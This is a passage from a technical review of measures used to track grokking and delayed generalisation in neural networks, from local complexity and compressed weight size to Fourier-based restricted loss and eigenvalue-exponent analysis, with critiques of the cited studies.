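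2. Feed these points into the first layer and count the neurons that are on for some of them and off for others. The boundary of each such neuron must pass between the points.
3. Send the 50 points on to the next layer and repeat.

They then average the result over many data points, for example 1,000 MNIST training images. The calculation needs neither labels nor a loss function. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights by a constant does not move any boundary, so local complexity, unlike C, does not change with confidence.

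The method is approximate because each layer stretches the small neighbourhood that the 50 points enclose. In a convolutional network, Humayun and colleagues found that the distortion stayed low for steps of up to 0.014. Their count also followed the same trend as an exact calculation at 20 checkpoints of an MNIST network.

### Regions that move to the decision boundary

Humayun and colleagues describe three phases of training. Local complexity falls at first, rises until the network has fitted its training data, and then falls again. The first fall does not appear when MNIST networks start with enlarged weights, the version of the task that produces grokking.

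In the final fall, complexity drops around the training images, the test images and randomly chosen points alike, because the region boundaries gather along the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes from one digit to another. Humayun and colleagues found this by drawing the exact regions on flat slices through the input space. Late in an MNIST run, two patches at the decision boundary contained about 123,000 and 88,000 regions, while two patches of the same size further away contained about 33,000 and 32,000.

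Intuitively, if the output is almost linear around each image, a small change to the image is unlikely to change the answer, and a dense band of regions at the boundary lets the network switch sharply between answers.

According to Humayun and colleagues, the final fall always begins before delayed generalisation. It did so on MNIST with starting weights eight times the usual size, and they saw the same migration in a transformer that grokked modular addition. Most of their other examples concern a different delay, which they call delayed robustness. Networks trained in the ordinary way on photographs generalised promptly, but only much later learned to resist images altered slightly to fool them. Most of these runs used no weight decay, so the migration does not require it.

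Other results from the same paper weaken the link between local complexity and generalisation. When Humayun and colleagues trained MNIST networks on random labels, the migration still occurred, though it came later with more examples. Local complexity can therefore fall even when a network has nothing general to learn. In some of their runs, strong weight decay delayed or removed the final fall around training points, although it usually makes generalisation happen sooner.

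Generalisation doesn't depend on the final fall in local complexity. In an 18-layer network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, local complexity kept rising and showed no sign of migration. The network used batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's input using the current batch of examples. Networks of this kind still classify new photographs well.

Humayun and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of why local complexity rises and falls, or why the regions migrate so late. They also did not test whether forcing the regions to move earlier would make the network generalise sooner.

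### Compressing the network

The third approach measures how many bits it takes to describe the network. The ideal quantity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A very short program can print a million copies of the digit 1, but printing a million random digits takes a program about as long as the string. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, but the combined size of any compressed file and the program that unpacks it gives an upper bound.

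Compressing the weights as they stand is of little use, because they contain so much noise from their random starting values and from training. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, therefore remove detail that the network does not need, and only then compress what is left:

1. Replace each weight matrix with its strongest patterns, keeping enough of them to make up a share τ of the sum of the singular values.
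2. Round every remaining number to the nearest multiple of a step Δ. With Δ = 0.1, the weights 0.213, 0.187 and −0.008 become 0.2, 0.2 and 0.
3. Check that the training loss has changed by less than a tolerance ε.
4. Compress the result with bzip2, a standard compression program, and record the size.

A search over τ and Δ finds the smallest file that passes the check. The method uses patterns only where they save space. A 128-by-512 matrix has 65,536 entries and each pattern takes 640 numbers, so patterns save space only if there are 102 or fewer.

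DeMoss and colleagues trained small transformers on four operations modulo 113 with six random seeds. With weight decay, the networks' compressed size rose during memorisation, peaked, and fell as they generalised. Without regularisation, it rose and stayed high, and the networks never generalised.

An untrained network's weights are random and contribute almost nothing to its performance. Setting them all to zero makes the network give each of the 113 answers the same probability, for a loss of ln 113, or about 4.7. If the untrained network's loss is already close to that, the search can discard nearly everything. The compressed size therefore grows only once training has put something into the weights that the network needs.

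DeMoss and colleagues also explain why the weight norm is an incomplete measure of complexity. A weight of size up to A, stored to a precision d, can hold log₂(A/d) bits, which is about 10 bits when A = 1 and d = 0.001. Halving the weight's range removes one bit, but rounding it to the nearest 0.1 removes between six and seven. Weight decay limits the range but not the precision, so the network can still store information in the fine detail of its weights.

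How well the method works depends on the coarsening. Without it, the compressed size hardly changed over a whole run. With rounding alone, the files were about twice as large as with the full method, and the rise and fall did not appear in the weight-decay runs on addition and subtraction. The main charts use a generous tolerance of ε = 1. If the original network's training loss is close to zero, its copy can have a loss of nearly 1, which means it typically assigns the correct answer a probability of only 37%. But stricter and looser tolerances gave the same rise and fall.

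Confidence can still affect the result through the tolerance ε, because a network with larger margins can lose more detail before its loss changes by that amount. Scale alone makes little difference, since multiplying the weights and Δ by the same constant leaves the pattern of rounded values unchanged.

One attraction of the compressed size is that theory links it to test error. If K is a network's description length in bits and n is the number of training examples, then with high probability the test error is at most the training error plus √(K/2n) and some smaller terms. For addition, n is about 2,550, so K would have to be below roughly 5,100 bits, or 640 bytes, for this limit to be less than 100%. None of the trained networks compressed to that size, as DeMoss and colleagues acknowledge, so the limit guarantees nothing about their test error.

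Networks trained with noise in the weights and a penalty on the entropy of the singular values also grokked, and they compressed better than networks trained with weight decay alone. This doesn't establish that lower complexity causes generalisation, because weight decay stayed on throughout and was enough to produce grokking by itself. Comparing the delay before generalisation with and without the added penalty would be more informative.

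### Patterns in blocks of weights

A second way to estimate description length ignores the loss altogether. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, use the block decomposition method. They sort each layer's weights into four equal groups by value, replace each weight with its group number, and cut the matrix into 4-by-4 blocks. The total is

K = Σ_b [c(b) + log₂ n_b]

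where the sum runs over the different blocks b, n_b is the number of times each occurs, and c(b) is its own complexity. A block that occurs eight times therefore costs only three bits more than a block that occurs once.

The values of c(b) come from earlier work that ran a huge number of very small computer programs and recorded their output. A pattern counts as simple if many of the programs print it. That work covers blocks of zeros and ones, of which there are 65,536 at this size. With four symbols there are over four billion possible blocks, and the paper's method section does not explain how it assigns values to them.

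Zhang and colleagues trained a 48-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97, using half of the pairs. K stayed high while the network memorised, fell sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000 as test accuracy rose, and was lowest at step 100,000. Unlike the complexity measured by DeMoss and colleagues, K did not rise at first, because this method counts random starting weights as complex whether or not the network needs them.

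The transformer was unusually deep for this task, so K might have fallen only because the network learned to bypass superfluous layers. To check, Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with a standard two-layer transformer. K again stayed high, then fell as test accuracy rose. The deep network did bypass many of its layers, but the fall in K does not require spare layers.

Two further controls support the result. A network trained on random labels did not generalise, and its K remained high. Most of the other measures have not been tested for false alarms in this way. Shuffling the weights of a network that had generalised raised K almost to its starting value, so K depends on how the weights are arranged. Uniform shrinkage can't change K, because a quarter of the weights always fall into each group.

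The arrangement is partly arbitrary, though. Reordering the hidden neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged but changes which weights share a block, so K can change. The shuffling control doesn't address this, because it scrambles individual weights and destroys the function too.

It is also unclear what the method adds to simpler ones. Zhang and colleagues found that effective rank and the entropy of the singular values fell at the same time as K, though slightly less sharply. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* reports that effective rank fell after generalisation, so the timing seems to vary with the network or with how effective rank is measured.

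The paper has some inconsistencies that call for caution. Zhang and colleagues refer to more than 1.5 billion parameters, but the dimensions they list imply about 150 million. The deep network can do without 16 of its middle layers according to the main text, but about 40 according to the appendix.

### Cost, settings and timing

Description length has two rows in the table below because the two methods work so differently.

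| Measure | What it counts | Work per checkpoint | Free settings | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (C) | Change in output probabilities | One extra pass through the data for each random deletion | Share of weights deleted, choice of layer, number of draws | Falls with generalisation, no lead reported |
| Local complexity | Neuron boundaries near data points | 50 extra points for every data point | Step size, number of directions | Final fall reported to begin before test accuracy rises |
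| Compressed size | Bytes in the smallest acceptable copy | A search that coarsens, tests and compresses many copies | Loss tolerance, coarsening method, compression program | Peaks at memorisation, falls as test accuracy rises |
| Block decomposition | Different and repeated patterns of weights | Looking up every block, with no data needed | Number of groups, block size | Falls as test accuracy rises |

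Deletion takes the least compute of the measures that use data. Local complexity took about 28 seconds for 1,000 images in the ImageNet network on a single graphics processor, so measuring it at 200 checkpoints would take about an hour and a half.

Chou and colleagues object that local complexity has settings that need tuning for each architecture, and that it applies only to networks with piecewise linear activation functions, such as ReLU. The original paper partly supports the first objection. Humayun and colleagues reduced the step from 0.005 to 0.0001 for one of their larger networks, and in their shallowest MNIST network, the final fall was visible with large steps but not with small ones. Against the second objection, they found that local complexity followed a similar course in networks with GELU. One can still count the GELU neurons whose input changes sign, but a smooth function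 has no linear regions, so it is less clear what the count means. The settings for block decomposition seem to matter less, since changing the number of groups and the block size altered the values of K but not when they fell.

Zhang and colleagues make conflicting claims about when complexity falls. They say in their introduction that it decreases continuously while both accuracies are still flat, which would make it an early warning of generalisation. But in their results, they report that complexity plateaus until the network starts to generalise.

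Of these measures, only local complexity has been reported to change before test accuracy does, but it also falls in networks trained on random labels.

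## Measures read from the learned algorithm, and general substitutes

A measure built from the rule that a network has to learn should not show progress when the network is only fitting random labels. Nanda and colleagues built two such measures for modular addition. They first worked out how a trained transformer computes its answers, then went back through its training to see when that method appeared.

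### Addition as rotation

Adding modulo p is like adding hours on a clock with p hours, where going past the top of the dial leads back to the start. The transformer places each number on a circle in this way. For a whole number k, the frequency, each step from one number to the next covers k/p of a full turn. The number a therefore sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. The network adds two numbers in three steps:

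1. The embedding turns a and b into the sines and cosines of their angles.
2. The attention and hidden layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the total angle:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

3. For every possible answer c, the output layer computes

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

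A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. Because p is prime, this happens only when c = (a + b) mod p, so the correct answer gets the largest logit.

Take p = 7, k = 1, a = 3 and b = 5. Each step is 51.4°, so 3 sits at 154.3° and 5 at 257.1°. Their cosines are −0.90 and −0.22, and their sines are 0.43 and −0.97. The identities in step 2 give a cosine of 0.62 and a sine of 0.78 for the sum of the two angles. This is the position of 1 on the circle, which is correct because 8 mod 7 = 1. The table shows the result of step 3 for this frequency and for k = 2.

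| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

With k = 1 alone, the correct answer leads by only 0.38. Adding the second frequency widens the lead to 1.60, because both waves peak at the correct answer and partly cancel elsewhere.

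At p = 113, a single frequency works much less well. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct one. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so a network that adds the two scores can easily separate it from the correct answer.

### Evidence for the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues found the circles by taking the Fourier transform of the embedding, which splits any pattern over the numbers 0 to 112 into waves of 56 frequencies. Only six had an appreciable size, and the later layers used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

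They then checked whether these five waves could explain the network's answers. A weighted sum of the five cosines from step 3 accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits. Replacing the logits with this sum lowered the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so what the sum left out was mostly noise. When they instead removed the corresponding sines and cosines from the hidden layer's output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is higher than the loss from giving every answer the same probability.

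Four more networks with the same design but different random seeds used the same algorithm, each with its own three or four frequencies. Networks with other training fractions and other primes also used it, provided they were trained with weight decay and generalised. Networks trained with dropout matched the formula less closely.

### Restricted and excluded loss

The five key frequencies let researchers split the network's output into two parts at any point in training. For each possible answer, the logits over all pairs (a, b) form a 113-by-113 grid. A two-dimensional Fourier transform separates this grid into waves.

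*Restricted loss* is the loss after removing everything from the model's logits except their average and the waves cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) at the key frequencies. It is low once these waves are good enough to solve the task.

*Excluded loss* is the loss on the training examples when only the key frequencies are removed. Memorised answers follow no regular pattern, so they should be spread thinly over all frequencies, and removing a few should raise the loss only slightly. But a network that relies on the algorithm should fail even on the training examples.

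In the main run, the two measures divided training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Flat | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

The rise in excluded loss is the most informative change. It shows that the network depends less and less on what it memorised, even though training loss stays flat during circuit formation. All five networks finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases varied in length.

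### Why the jump comes during cleanup

On a training pair, the memorising part and the algorithm favour the same answer, so one can replace the other without any visible change. On a test pair, the memorising part adds noise. Suppose the algorithm gives the correct answer a lead of 5 over some wrong answer, but the memorising part gives that wrong answer a lead of 8, so the network gets the pair wrong. If the memorising part then shrinks by half, the correct answer wins by 1, even though the algorithm has not improved. Test accuracy can therefore jump when the memorising part shrinks, long after most of the algorithm has formed.

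The Gini coefficient, which measures how unequally a total is divided, supports this explanation. Nanda and colleagues applied it to the sizes of the frequencies in the weights. It rose slowly during the first two phases and sharply during cleanup, when the remaining frequencies faded.

The weight norm also changes in each phase. In Omnigrok's run with similar settings, it rose to a peak during memorisation. Nanda and colleagues report that the squared norm fell smoothly during circuit formation and more steeply during cleanup. They infer that weight decay drives both of these later phases, using the same reasoning as the circuit-efficiency account.

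In this run, the norm started to fall at about the same time as excluded loss started to rise, some 8,000 epochs before the test loss dropped. The rise in excluded loss indicates that the norm is falling because a particular algorithm is taking over. A falling norm alone could also mean that the network's weights are just shrinking.

In a control run without weight decay, the network did not grok and its excluded loss did not rise. A harder test would use networks that have weight decay but still fail to generalise, such as those trained on only 10% or 20% of the pairs, because their weight norm may fall anyway.

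The other results on weight decay are less clear. Nanda and colleagues conclude that weaker decay slows grokking, but they report about 3,000 epochs for λ = 0.3 and 20,000 for λ = 3, which implies the opposite. The two figures are probably swapped. If so, the times are close to the 1/λ law, since networks with λ = 1 took 5,000 to 10,000 epochs. At p = 53, networks never generalised with λ = 1 but did with λ = 5. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a smaller table takes less weight to memorise, so decay must be stronger to favour the algorithm. But Varma and colleagues argue that λ penalises both circuits alike, in which case the networks with λ = 1 may only have needed more time.

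### What the two measures require

Both measures require understanding the finished network first, which took Nanda and colleagues a lot of manual work even for a one-layer transformer. Calculating them also requires the network's output for every possible input, which is easy to get for 12,769 pairs but impossible for photographs.

One variant slightly relaxes the first requirement. It computes the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and takes the highest, so it doesn't need the final network's key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues report that this gives broadly similar curves. Researchers could therefore use it to follow a new modular addition run while it is still training, as long as they expect the solution to consist of waves. The method doesn't work for a task with no known structure, because researchers wouldn't know which components to exclude.

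### A test on a parity checkerboard

Even when the structure is known in advance, such measures may give almost no warning. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, tested them on a task where the rule is a single pattern. The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 47 and has to decide whether they have the same parity, so the correct answers form a checkerboard on a 48-by-48 grid. The network had four hidden layers of 128 tanh neurons and trained on 304 examples with λ = 5.

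The split needs no reverse engineering because the rule is known. One subtracts the average logit from the grid and measures how strongly the rest follows the checkerboard. For example, a 2-by-2 grid might have logits of 3 and −1 in the first row and 0 and 2 in the second, where a positive logit means "same parity". The average is 1, and the checkerboard part is 1.5 on the diagonal and −1.5 off it. Adding them gives restricted logits of 2.5 and −0.5 in the first row and −0.5 and 2.5 in the second. All four are correct, although the full network was undecided about the cell with logit 0.

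Lin and Wang computed this and three other quantities in four runs with a clear delay.

| Measure | Behaviour before generalisation |
|---|---|
| Restricted loss | Near chance until about 50 epochs before the test loss began to fall |
| Excluded loss | Kept falling, and rose only around the transition |
| Distance of all weights from their starting values | Levelled off early and then barely changed |
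| Strength of the checkerboard in the last hidden layer | Near zero until the transition |

Only restricted loss gave any advance signal. Its 50-epoch lead was at most 1% of the delay, which lasted at least 5,000 epochs in these runs. That lead spans two measurements at the 25-epoch interval Lin and Wang used for their accuracy curves. The smooth progress on modular addition is therefore not a general feature of grokking, at least as these measures detect it.

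The test has some gaps. The third measure is an overall distance, which can hide the growth of a few important weights. It resembles the measure Barak and colleagues used to show hidden progress on sparse parity, but they tracked the largest movement of any single weight. The fourth measure detects only the finished rule. A network could first learn whether each number is odd or even and combine the two later, and an earlier layer might then show progress that the checkerboard misses.

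The choice of runs also favoured sudden transitions. Of 1,000 networks, 177 reached 95% test accuracy by the end of training, and 105 of those also had a long delay followed by a sharp rise. The runs in the test met both conditions.

### Short pulses of weight decay

Lin and Wang propose measuring how a network responds to a small disturbance. They save the complete state of training at points 25 epochs apart and make ten copies of each. In each copy, they raise or lower λ by between 0.05 and 0.25 for 500 epochs, restore it, and continue training until the copy generalises. They then compare how long the copy and the undisturbed run took to generalise. If nothing opposed it, the largest increase in λ would shrink the weights by about an extra 12%.

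Early in the delay, the size of the pulse had no consistent relation to its effect. Later, stronger increases brought generalisation forward more, and stronger decreases postponed it more. In the example run, this pattern appeared around epoch 5,000 to 5,500, when test accuracy was still at chance, roughly 4,000 epochs before the network reached 90% test accuracy.

The weight norm gave no comparable sign. Across 30 runs, its average stayed within about 4% of its value at memorisation for most of the delay, and its small changes were unrelated to the growing order. In the runs Lin and Wang show, the norm began a sustained fall only around when the test loss started to improve. Weight decay can therefore affect when the model generalises even while the norm is almost constant, because the gradient replaces what the decay removes.

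Later pulses also had less effect than early ones on which solution the network found. Lin and Wang tested this by interpolating linearly between the weights of a disturbed and an undisturbed network, each at 95% test accuracy. After early pulses, the test loss rose steeply between the two, which suggests that the networks had reached different solutions. This rise almost disappeared after late pulses, although they still changed the timing.

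Both findings also held for sparse parity and modular addition. When an L1 penalty replaced weight decay, a stronger penalty again led to earlier generalisation, but the clear ordering by penalty strength appeared only shortly before the transition.

This method can't give early warning of generalisation, even though it reveals an early change in the network. Finding out that the responses were in order at epoch 5,000 requires training the copies until they generalise, and by then the outcome is already known. In the example run, this took 3,310 extra training runs. The measure is also undefined for a copy that never reaches the accuracy threshold, so it can't be used to compare networks that generalise with networks that don't. It is better suited to studying when weight decay starts to control the timing than to monitoring a run.

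### Separating the features from the output layer

Chou and colleagues look for a general substitute that requires no knowledge of the rule. They divide any network into two parts:

f(x) = W·φ(x)

The encoder φ, which is every layer before the last, produces the representation, and the readout W, the last layer, turns it into logits. The encoder may develop useful features slowly while the readout quickly learns to use whatever separates the training examples. On this account, the difference in speed causes the delay in generalisation.

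The main measure of the encoder is the *critical dimension*, which is roughly the smallest number of dimensions to which we can randomly project the representations and still separate the classes with a flat boundary at least half the time. A lower value means the classes are easier to tell apart from many directions, not just from the best one.

A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose two classes have centres at 2 and −2 on the horizontal axis, each with a horizontal spread of 1. The best boundary gives 97.7% accuracy whatever the vertical spread. If we project the points onto a line at 45°, accuracy is about 98% with a vertical spread of 0.1, but only 65% with a vertical spread of 5. The critical dimension is higher in the second case, although the best boundary is equally accurate in both.

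Two more measures concern the readout:

- A *linear probe* is a new readout trained on the same features with strong weight decay. If it does much better on test examples than the network's own readout, the features are better than the network's accuracy suggests.
- *Kernel alignment* is high when examples with the same label have similar representations. Under idealised conditions and apart from a normalising factor, it gives the speed at which a new readout would start to reduce the loss. Higher alignment on training examples than on test examples means that updates to the readout favour the training set.

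### What happens during the delay

Chou and colleagues applied these measures to addition modulo 113, composing permutations of five objects, and sparse parity with three relevant inputs out of 40. They trained a transformer and a simpler network without attention on each task, with three random seeds.

In every case, the critical dimension began to fall before test accuracy started to rise. Depending on the task and network, 20–80% of the total fall on training examples came before that point, as did 5–50% of the fall on test examples. Chou and colleagues conclude that features improve gradually throughout training. This contradicts a strict version of the lazy-training account, in which features stay fixed until generalisation begins, but the results fit well with a version in which features change slowly all along.

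The percentages overstate the progress during the delay because they include changes from before training accuracy reached 100%. The training figures are also hard to interpret, since a network can separate its training examples by memorising them. The test figures are more relevant, but the smallest change among them, 5%, would be hard to notice during a run.

Kernel alignment was much higher on training examples than on test examples during the delay. In the permutation network without attention, the gap peaked around the time training accuracy reached its maximum and closed as the network generalised. The gap was much smaller in control networks that did not grok. But in five of the six comparisons the controls had more training data, which should by itself narrow the gap. The controls also don't show what happens in a network that memorises and never generalises.

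Chou and colleagues use further geometric measures to argue that the two kinds of network separate their classes in different ways. One measure compares the directions in which different classes vary. They write in the main text that a higher value makes classes easier to separate, but in the appendix that it makes them harder to separate, so this part of the argument needs correcting before anyone relies on it.

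### The MNIST delay as a side effect

Chou and colleagues also applied the decomposition to a network trained on 1,000 MNIST images with starting weights six times the standard size, a set-up close to Omnigrok's. Before test accuracy rose, the critical dimension increased and the linear probe became less accurate, so the features were getting worse, whereas in the other tasks they were slowly improving. Chou and colleagues call this spurious grokking and attribute it to the unusual set-up. With standard starting weights and 10,000 images, generalisation was no longer delayed and the features no longer got worse.

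They also note that the network ended at about 80% test accuracy, while a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, can reach nearly 98%. They do not say how many images the support vector machine needs to reach that accuracy, so the comparison may be unfair, and the worsening features are stronger evidence.

This result affects Golechha's proposed measures, because much of the evidence for them comes from nearly the same MNIST set-up. A measure that tracks the late improvement there may be tracking recovery from a bad start, and it may not behave the same way on modular addition.

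### General or task-specific?

The decomposition applies far more widely than restricted and excluded loss. It requires only the representations and the labels, and it worked with two kinds of network on three tasks without any analysis of how the networks solved them. The geometric calculations took about a minute per checkpoint on an ordinary processor.

There is no good evidence that a measure read from the learned algorithm gives an earlier or more reliable signal than a general one. Chou and colleagues argue that their general measures reveal hidden progress as well as the task-specific ones do, but they support this by discussing earlier work, not by comparing the measures on the same runs. They accept that their measures are harder to interpret. A rise in excluded loss on modular addition shows that the network now depends on a particular algorithm, whereas a fall in critical dimension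 shows that the classes are becoming easier to separate, which could happen for several reasons.

Neither approach includes a rule for predicting when a network will generalise. The parity checkerboard would be a good task for comparing them, because the task-specific measures gave so little warning there. If the critical dimension on test examples fell steadily during those 5,000 epochs, the general measure would have detected something that the task-specific ones missed.

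## Training past generalisation: a test of all the measures

Most grokking experiments end soon after test accuracy rises. The runs in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), for instance, stop once test accuracy passes 98% at three evaluations in a row. Prakash and Martin kept training their MNIST network for ten million steps, a hundred times as long as Golechha did. Its test accuracy peaked after about a million steps and then fell to roughly 50%, while its training accuracy stayed at 100%. They call this late drop anti-grokking.

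The fall in test accuracy makes the run a useful test. If the level of a measure indicates how well a network generalises, the measure should change direction when test accuracy does, whereas a quantity that only changes with training time will keep moving in the same direction after the peak.

### What happened to the network

The set-up was close to Omnigrok's, with squared error and starting weights eight times the standard size, but it used η = 0.0005 and no weight decay. Training accuracy levelled off between 10,000 and 100,000 steps, and test accuracy then rose quickly.

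Varma and colleagues had already made networks stop generalising by shrinking the training set. Here the training set stayed the same, and the networks were trained without weight decay, even though the circuit-efficiency account depends on weight decay.

In the abstract of their 2026 extension, Prakash and Martin state that test accuracy collapses "back to chance" on both MNIST and modular addition. In their own figures, however, it falls only to about 50% on MNIST, where chance is 10%, and to 60–70% on addition modulo 113, where chance is under 1%.

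Prakash and Martin also displayed the strongest pattern in the first layer's weights as an image. It began as noise, became a smooth ring at peak accuracy, and ended as a shape resembling an 8. They interpret the last stage as memorisation of particular digits. In a third paper, *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026), they fed the collapsed network random noise with the same mean and variance as the MNIST images. The network classified almost all of the noise as a 5, with nearly constant confidence. They infer that the network had come to rely on the overall size of the pixel values instead of the shape of the digit.

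### The older measures during the collapse

Prakash and Martin tracked the weight norm and Golechha's three measures throughout the run. None of these measures clearly indicated that generalisation was failing.

The norm and activation sparsity rose as the network generalised and generally kept rising as test accuracy fell. Sparsity was also similar at peak accuracy and during the collapse, so a single sparsity measurement was not enough to distinguish the two states.

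The evidence on absolute weight entropy is inconsistent. The 2025 paper reports a sharp fall during the collapse, which would wrongly suggest generalisation, but in the 2026 extension Prakash and Martin describe the late curves of all three measures as stable or lacking distinct features.

Local circuit complexity, which should be low in a network that generalises, stayed low throughout the collapse, with some noise at the end. This is probably because Prakash and Martin define it on the training images, which the network still classified perfectly. Removing a few weights can leave the network's answers on those images nearly unchanged, even when its answers on new images are wrong. The measure needs no labels, so it would be easy to repeat the calculation on test images.

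The older measures may still be useful for studying how a network first generalises. The collapsed network did not return to its earlier memorising state, and a network could become sparser both when it finds a good solution and when it later damages that solution. But we can't use the level of any of these measures to judge how well a network generalises. The comparison also leaves out several newer measures, including spectral entropy, compressed size and critical dimension.

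### An exponent for the eigenvalues

Prakash and Martin propose two measures of their own, which require only the weights. The first describes how a layer's strength is distributed over its patterns. For a weight matrix W whose longer side has N entries, it works as follows:

1. Compute the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N. These are the squares of W's singular values, divided by N.
2. Choose a cut-off, x_min, and keep only the eigenvalues above it, which form the tail.
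3. Fit a power law to the tail, in which the density of eigenvalues of size x is proportional to x^(−α).

The exponent α has nothing to do with the output multiplier in the lazy-training experiments. The standard estimate from n tail eigenvalues is

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(xᵢ/x_min)

Tail eigenvalues of 1, 2, 4 and 8, with the cut-off x_min = 1, give α = 1.96. Raising x_min to 2 drops the smallest eigenvalue and gives α = 2.44, so the estimate depends on the cut-off. The software picks the cut-off at which the tail best matches a power law.

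A lower exponent means that large eigenvalues are more common. With α = 2, doubling a threshold halves the number of eigenvalues above it, whereas with α = 4 only an eighth remain. The exponent depends only on ratios of eigenvalues, so multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change it.

The interpretation comes from heavy-tailed self-regularisation, a theory Martin developed with Michael Mahoney. According to this theory, the ideal exponent is 2, a layer with an exponent below 2 has overfitted, one between 2 and 6 has learned useful structure, and one above 5 or 6 is close to random.

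### Correlation traps

The second measure looks for eigenvalues that remain unusually large after the matrix has lost its structure:

1. Shuffle all the entries of W at random.
2. Compute the eigenvalues again.
3. Compare them with the Marchenko–Pastur law, which gives the eigenvalues of a large matrix of independent random entries. If the entries have variance σ² and the shorter side has M entries, the largest eigenvalue should be about σ²(1 + √(M/N))².
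4. Count the eigenvalues that lie well beyond this edge. Each one is a correlation trap.

The edge is at 2.27σ² for the first MNIST layer, which has 200 by 784 weights, and at 4σ² for the second, which has 200 by 200.

Shuffling keeps the values of the weights but destroys their arrangement, so despite its name, a trap can't reflect correlations between entries. Prakash and Martin prove that a single huge weight w is enough to cause a trap, because it produces an eigenvalue of at least w²/N wherever shuffling puts it. In the first layer, the weight would have to be about 42 times the typical size, which means a magnitude of about 7 when measured against the starting weights. After the collapse, one first-layer weight had reached −14.8.

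The same calculation for the second layer gives a threshold of about 9, but the largest weight that Prakash and Martin report there is −4.7, so the trap in that layer probably has another cause. In the third paper, they suggest that several moderately large weights often act together. Another possible cause is a shift in the average weight, which would also survive shuffling and would produce exactly one outlier, the number they found in this layer.

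The table gives both measures for MNIST. Prakash and Martin do not report exponents by layer for the run with weight decay.

| Measure | Layer | About 100,000 steps | 1 million steps (peak accuracy) | 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent, λ = 0 | First | 5.0 ± 0.7 | 3.6 ± 0.5 | 0.9 ± 0.4 |
| Exponent, λ = 0 | Second | 2.9 ± 0.7 | 2.3 ± 0.2 | 1.3 ± 0.3 |
| Exponent, λ = 0 | Average | 4.0 ± 0.6 | 2.9 ± 0.2 | 1.1 ± 0.3 |
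| Traps, λ = 0 | First | 0 | 0 | 7.5 ± 5.6 |
| Traps, λ = 0 | Second | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Traps, λ = 0.01 | First | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Traps, λ = 0.01 | Second | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both measures distinguish the network that has not yet generalised from the one that no longer does, even though the two have the same training accuracy. Like sparsity, the exponent doesn't change direction at the peak. It falls throughout, and we can use it to identify the collapse only if we know in advance that the threshold is 2.

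That line doesn't fit these results well. In this run the average exponent was 2.9 at peak accuracy. Prakash and Martin acknowledge that it reached 2, the supposedly ideal value, only later, after traps had appeared and test accuracy had begun to fall. The run with λ = 0.01 fits the theory better. Its test accuracy slipped slightly after the peak and then stayed near the maximum for a long time, while the average exponent levelled off around 2.

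The first layer's final value of 0.9 is also odd, because the standard formula always gives more than 1. A fit with an upper cut-off can give less than 1, and the software does select a largest eigenvalue, which may explain the value. If so, the exponent depends on a second cut-off.

### On modular addition, the exponent rises

Prakash and Martin repeated the experiment with a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. Accuracy is averaged over checkpoints, and the other two measures are averaged over eight weight matrices.

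| Measure | Before generalisation | Around the peak | During the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 40% | 97% | 68% |
| Exponent | 4.10 | 2.02 | 3.89 |
| Traps per matrix | 0 | 0 | 4.88 |

At the peak, the average exponent was almost exactly 2, as the theory requires. During the collapse, it rose instead of falling. Prakash and Martin explain that the eigenvalues on this task follow a power law over their whole range, which they regard as strong overfitting in every phase, and that the traps distort the fit. They accept that the exponent may be unreliable here, and treat any departure from 2, combined with traps, as the sign of collapse.

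This saves the theory, but a rule that accepts movement in either direction is much harder to refute. The exponent can also no longer distinguish the collapsed network (3.89) from one that has not generalised yet (4.10), so that distinction now depends entirely on the traps.

The individual matrices also pose a problem for the dividing line at 2. Around the peak, when test accuracy was 97%, four of the eight had exponents below 2, the lowest being 1.56, but none did during the collapse. Prakash and Martin write that selected layers fell below 2 during the collapse, but the lowest value for the collapse in their table is 3.17.

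They also checked for the waves that such networks use to add. The same three frequencies were the strongest in the embedding at every stage. Their combined share of its power was 28% before generalisation, 89% at the peak and 12% after the collapse. This is a clear reversal, but the share doesn't follow test accuracy closely, since accuracy was 13% when the share was 28% and 60% when it was 12%.

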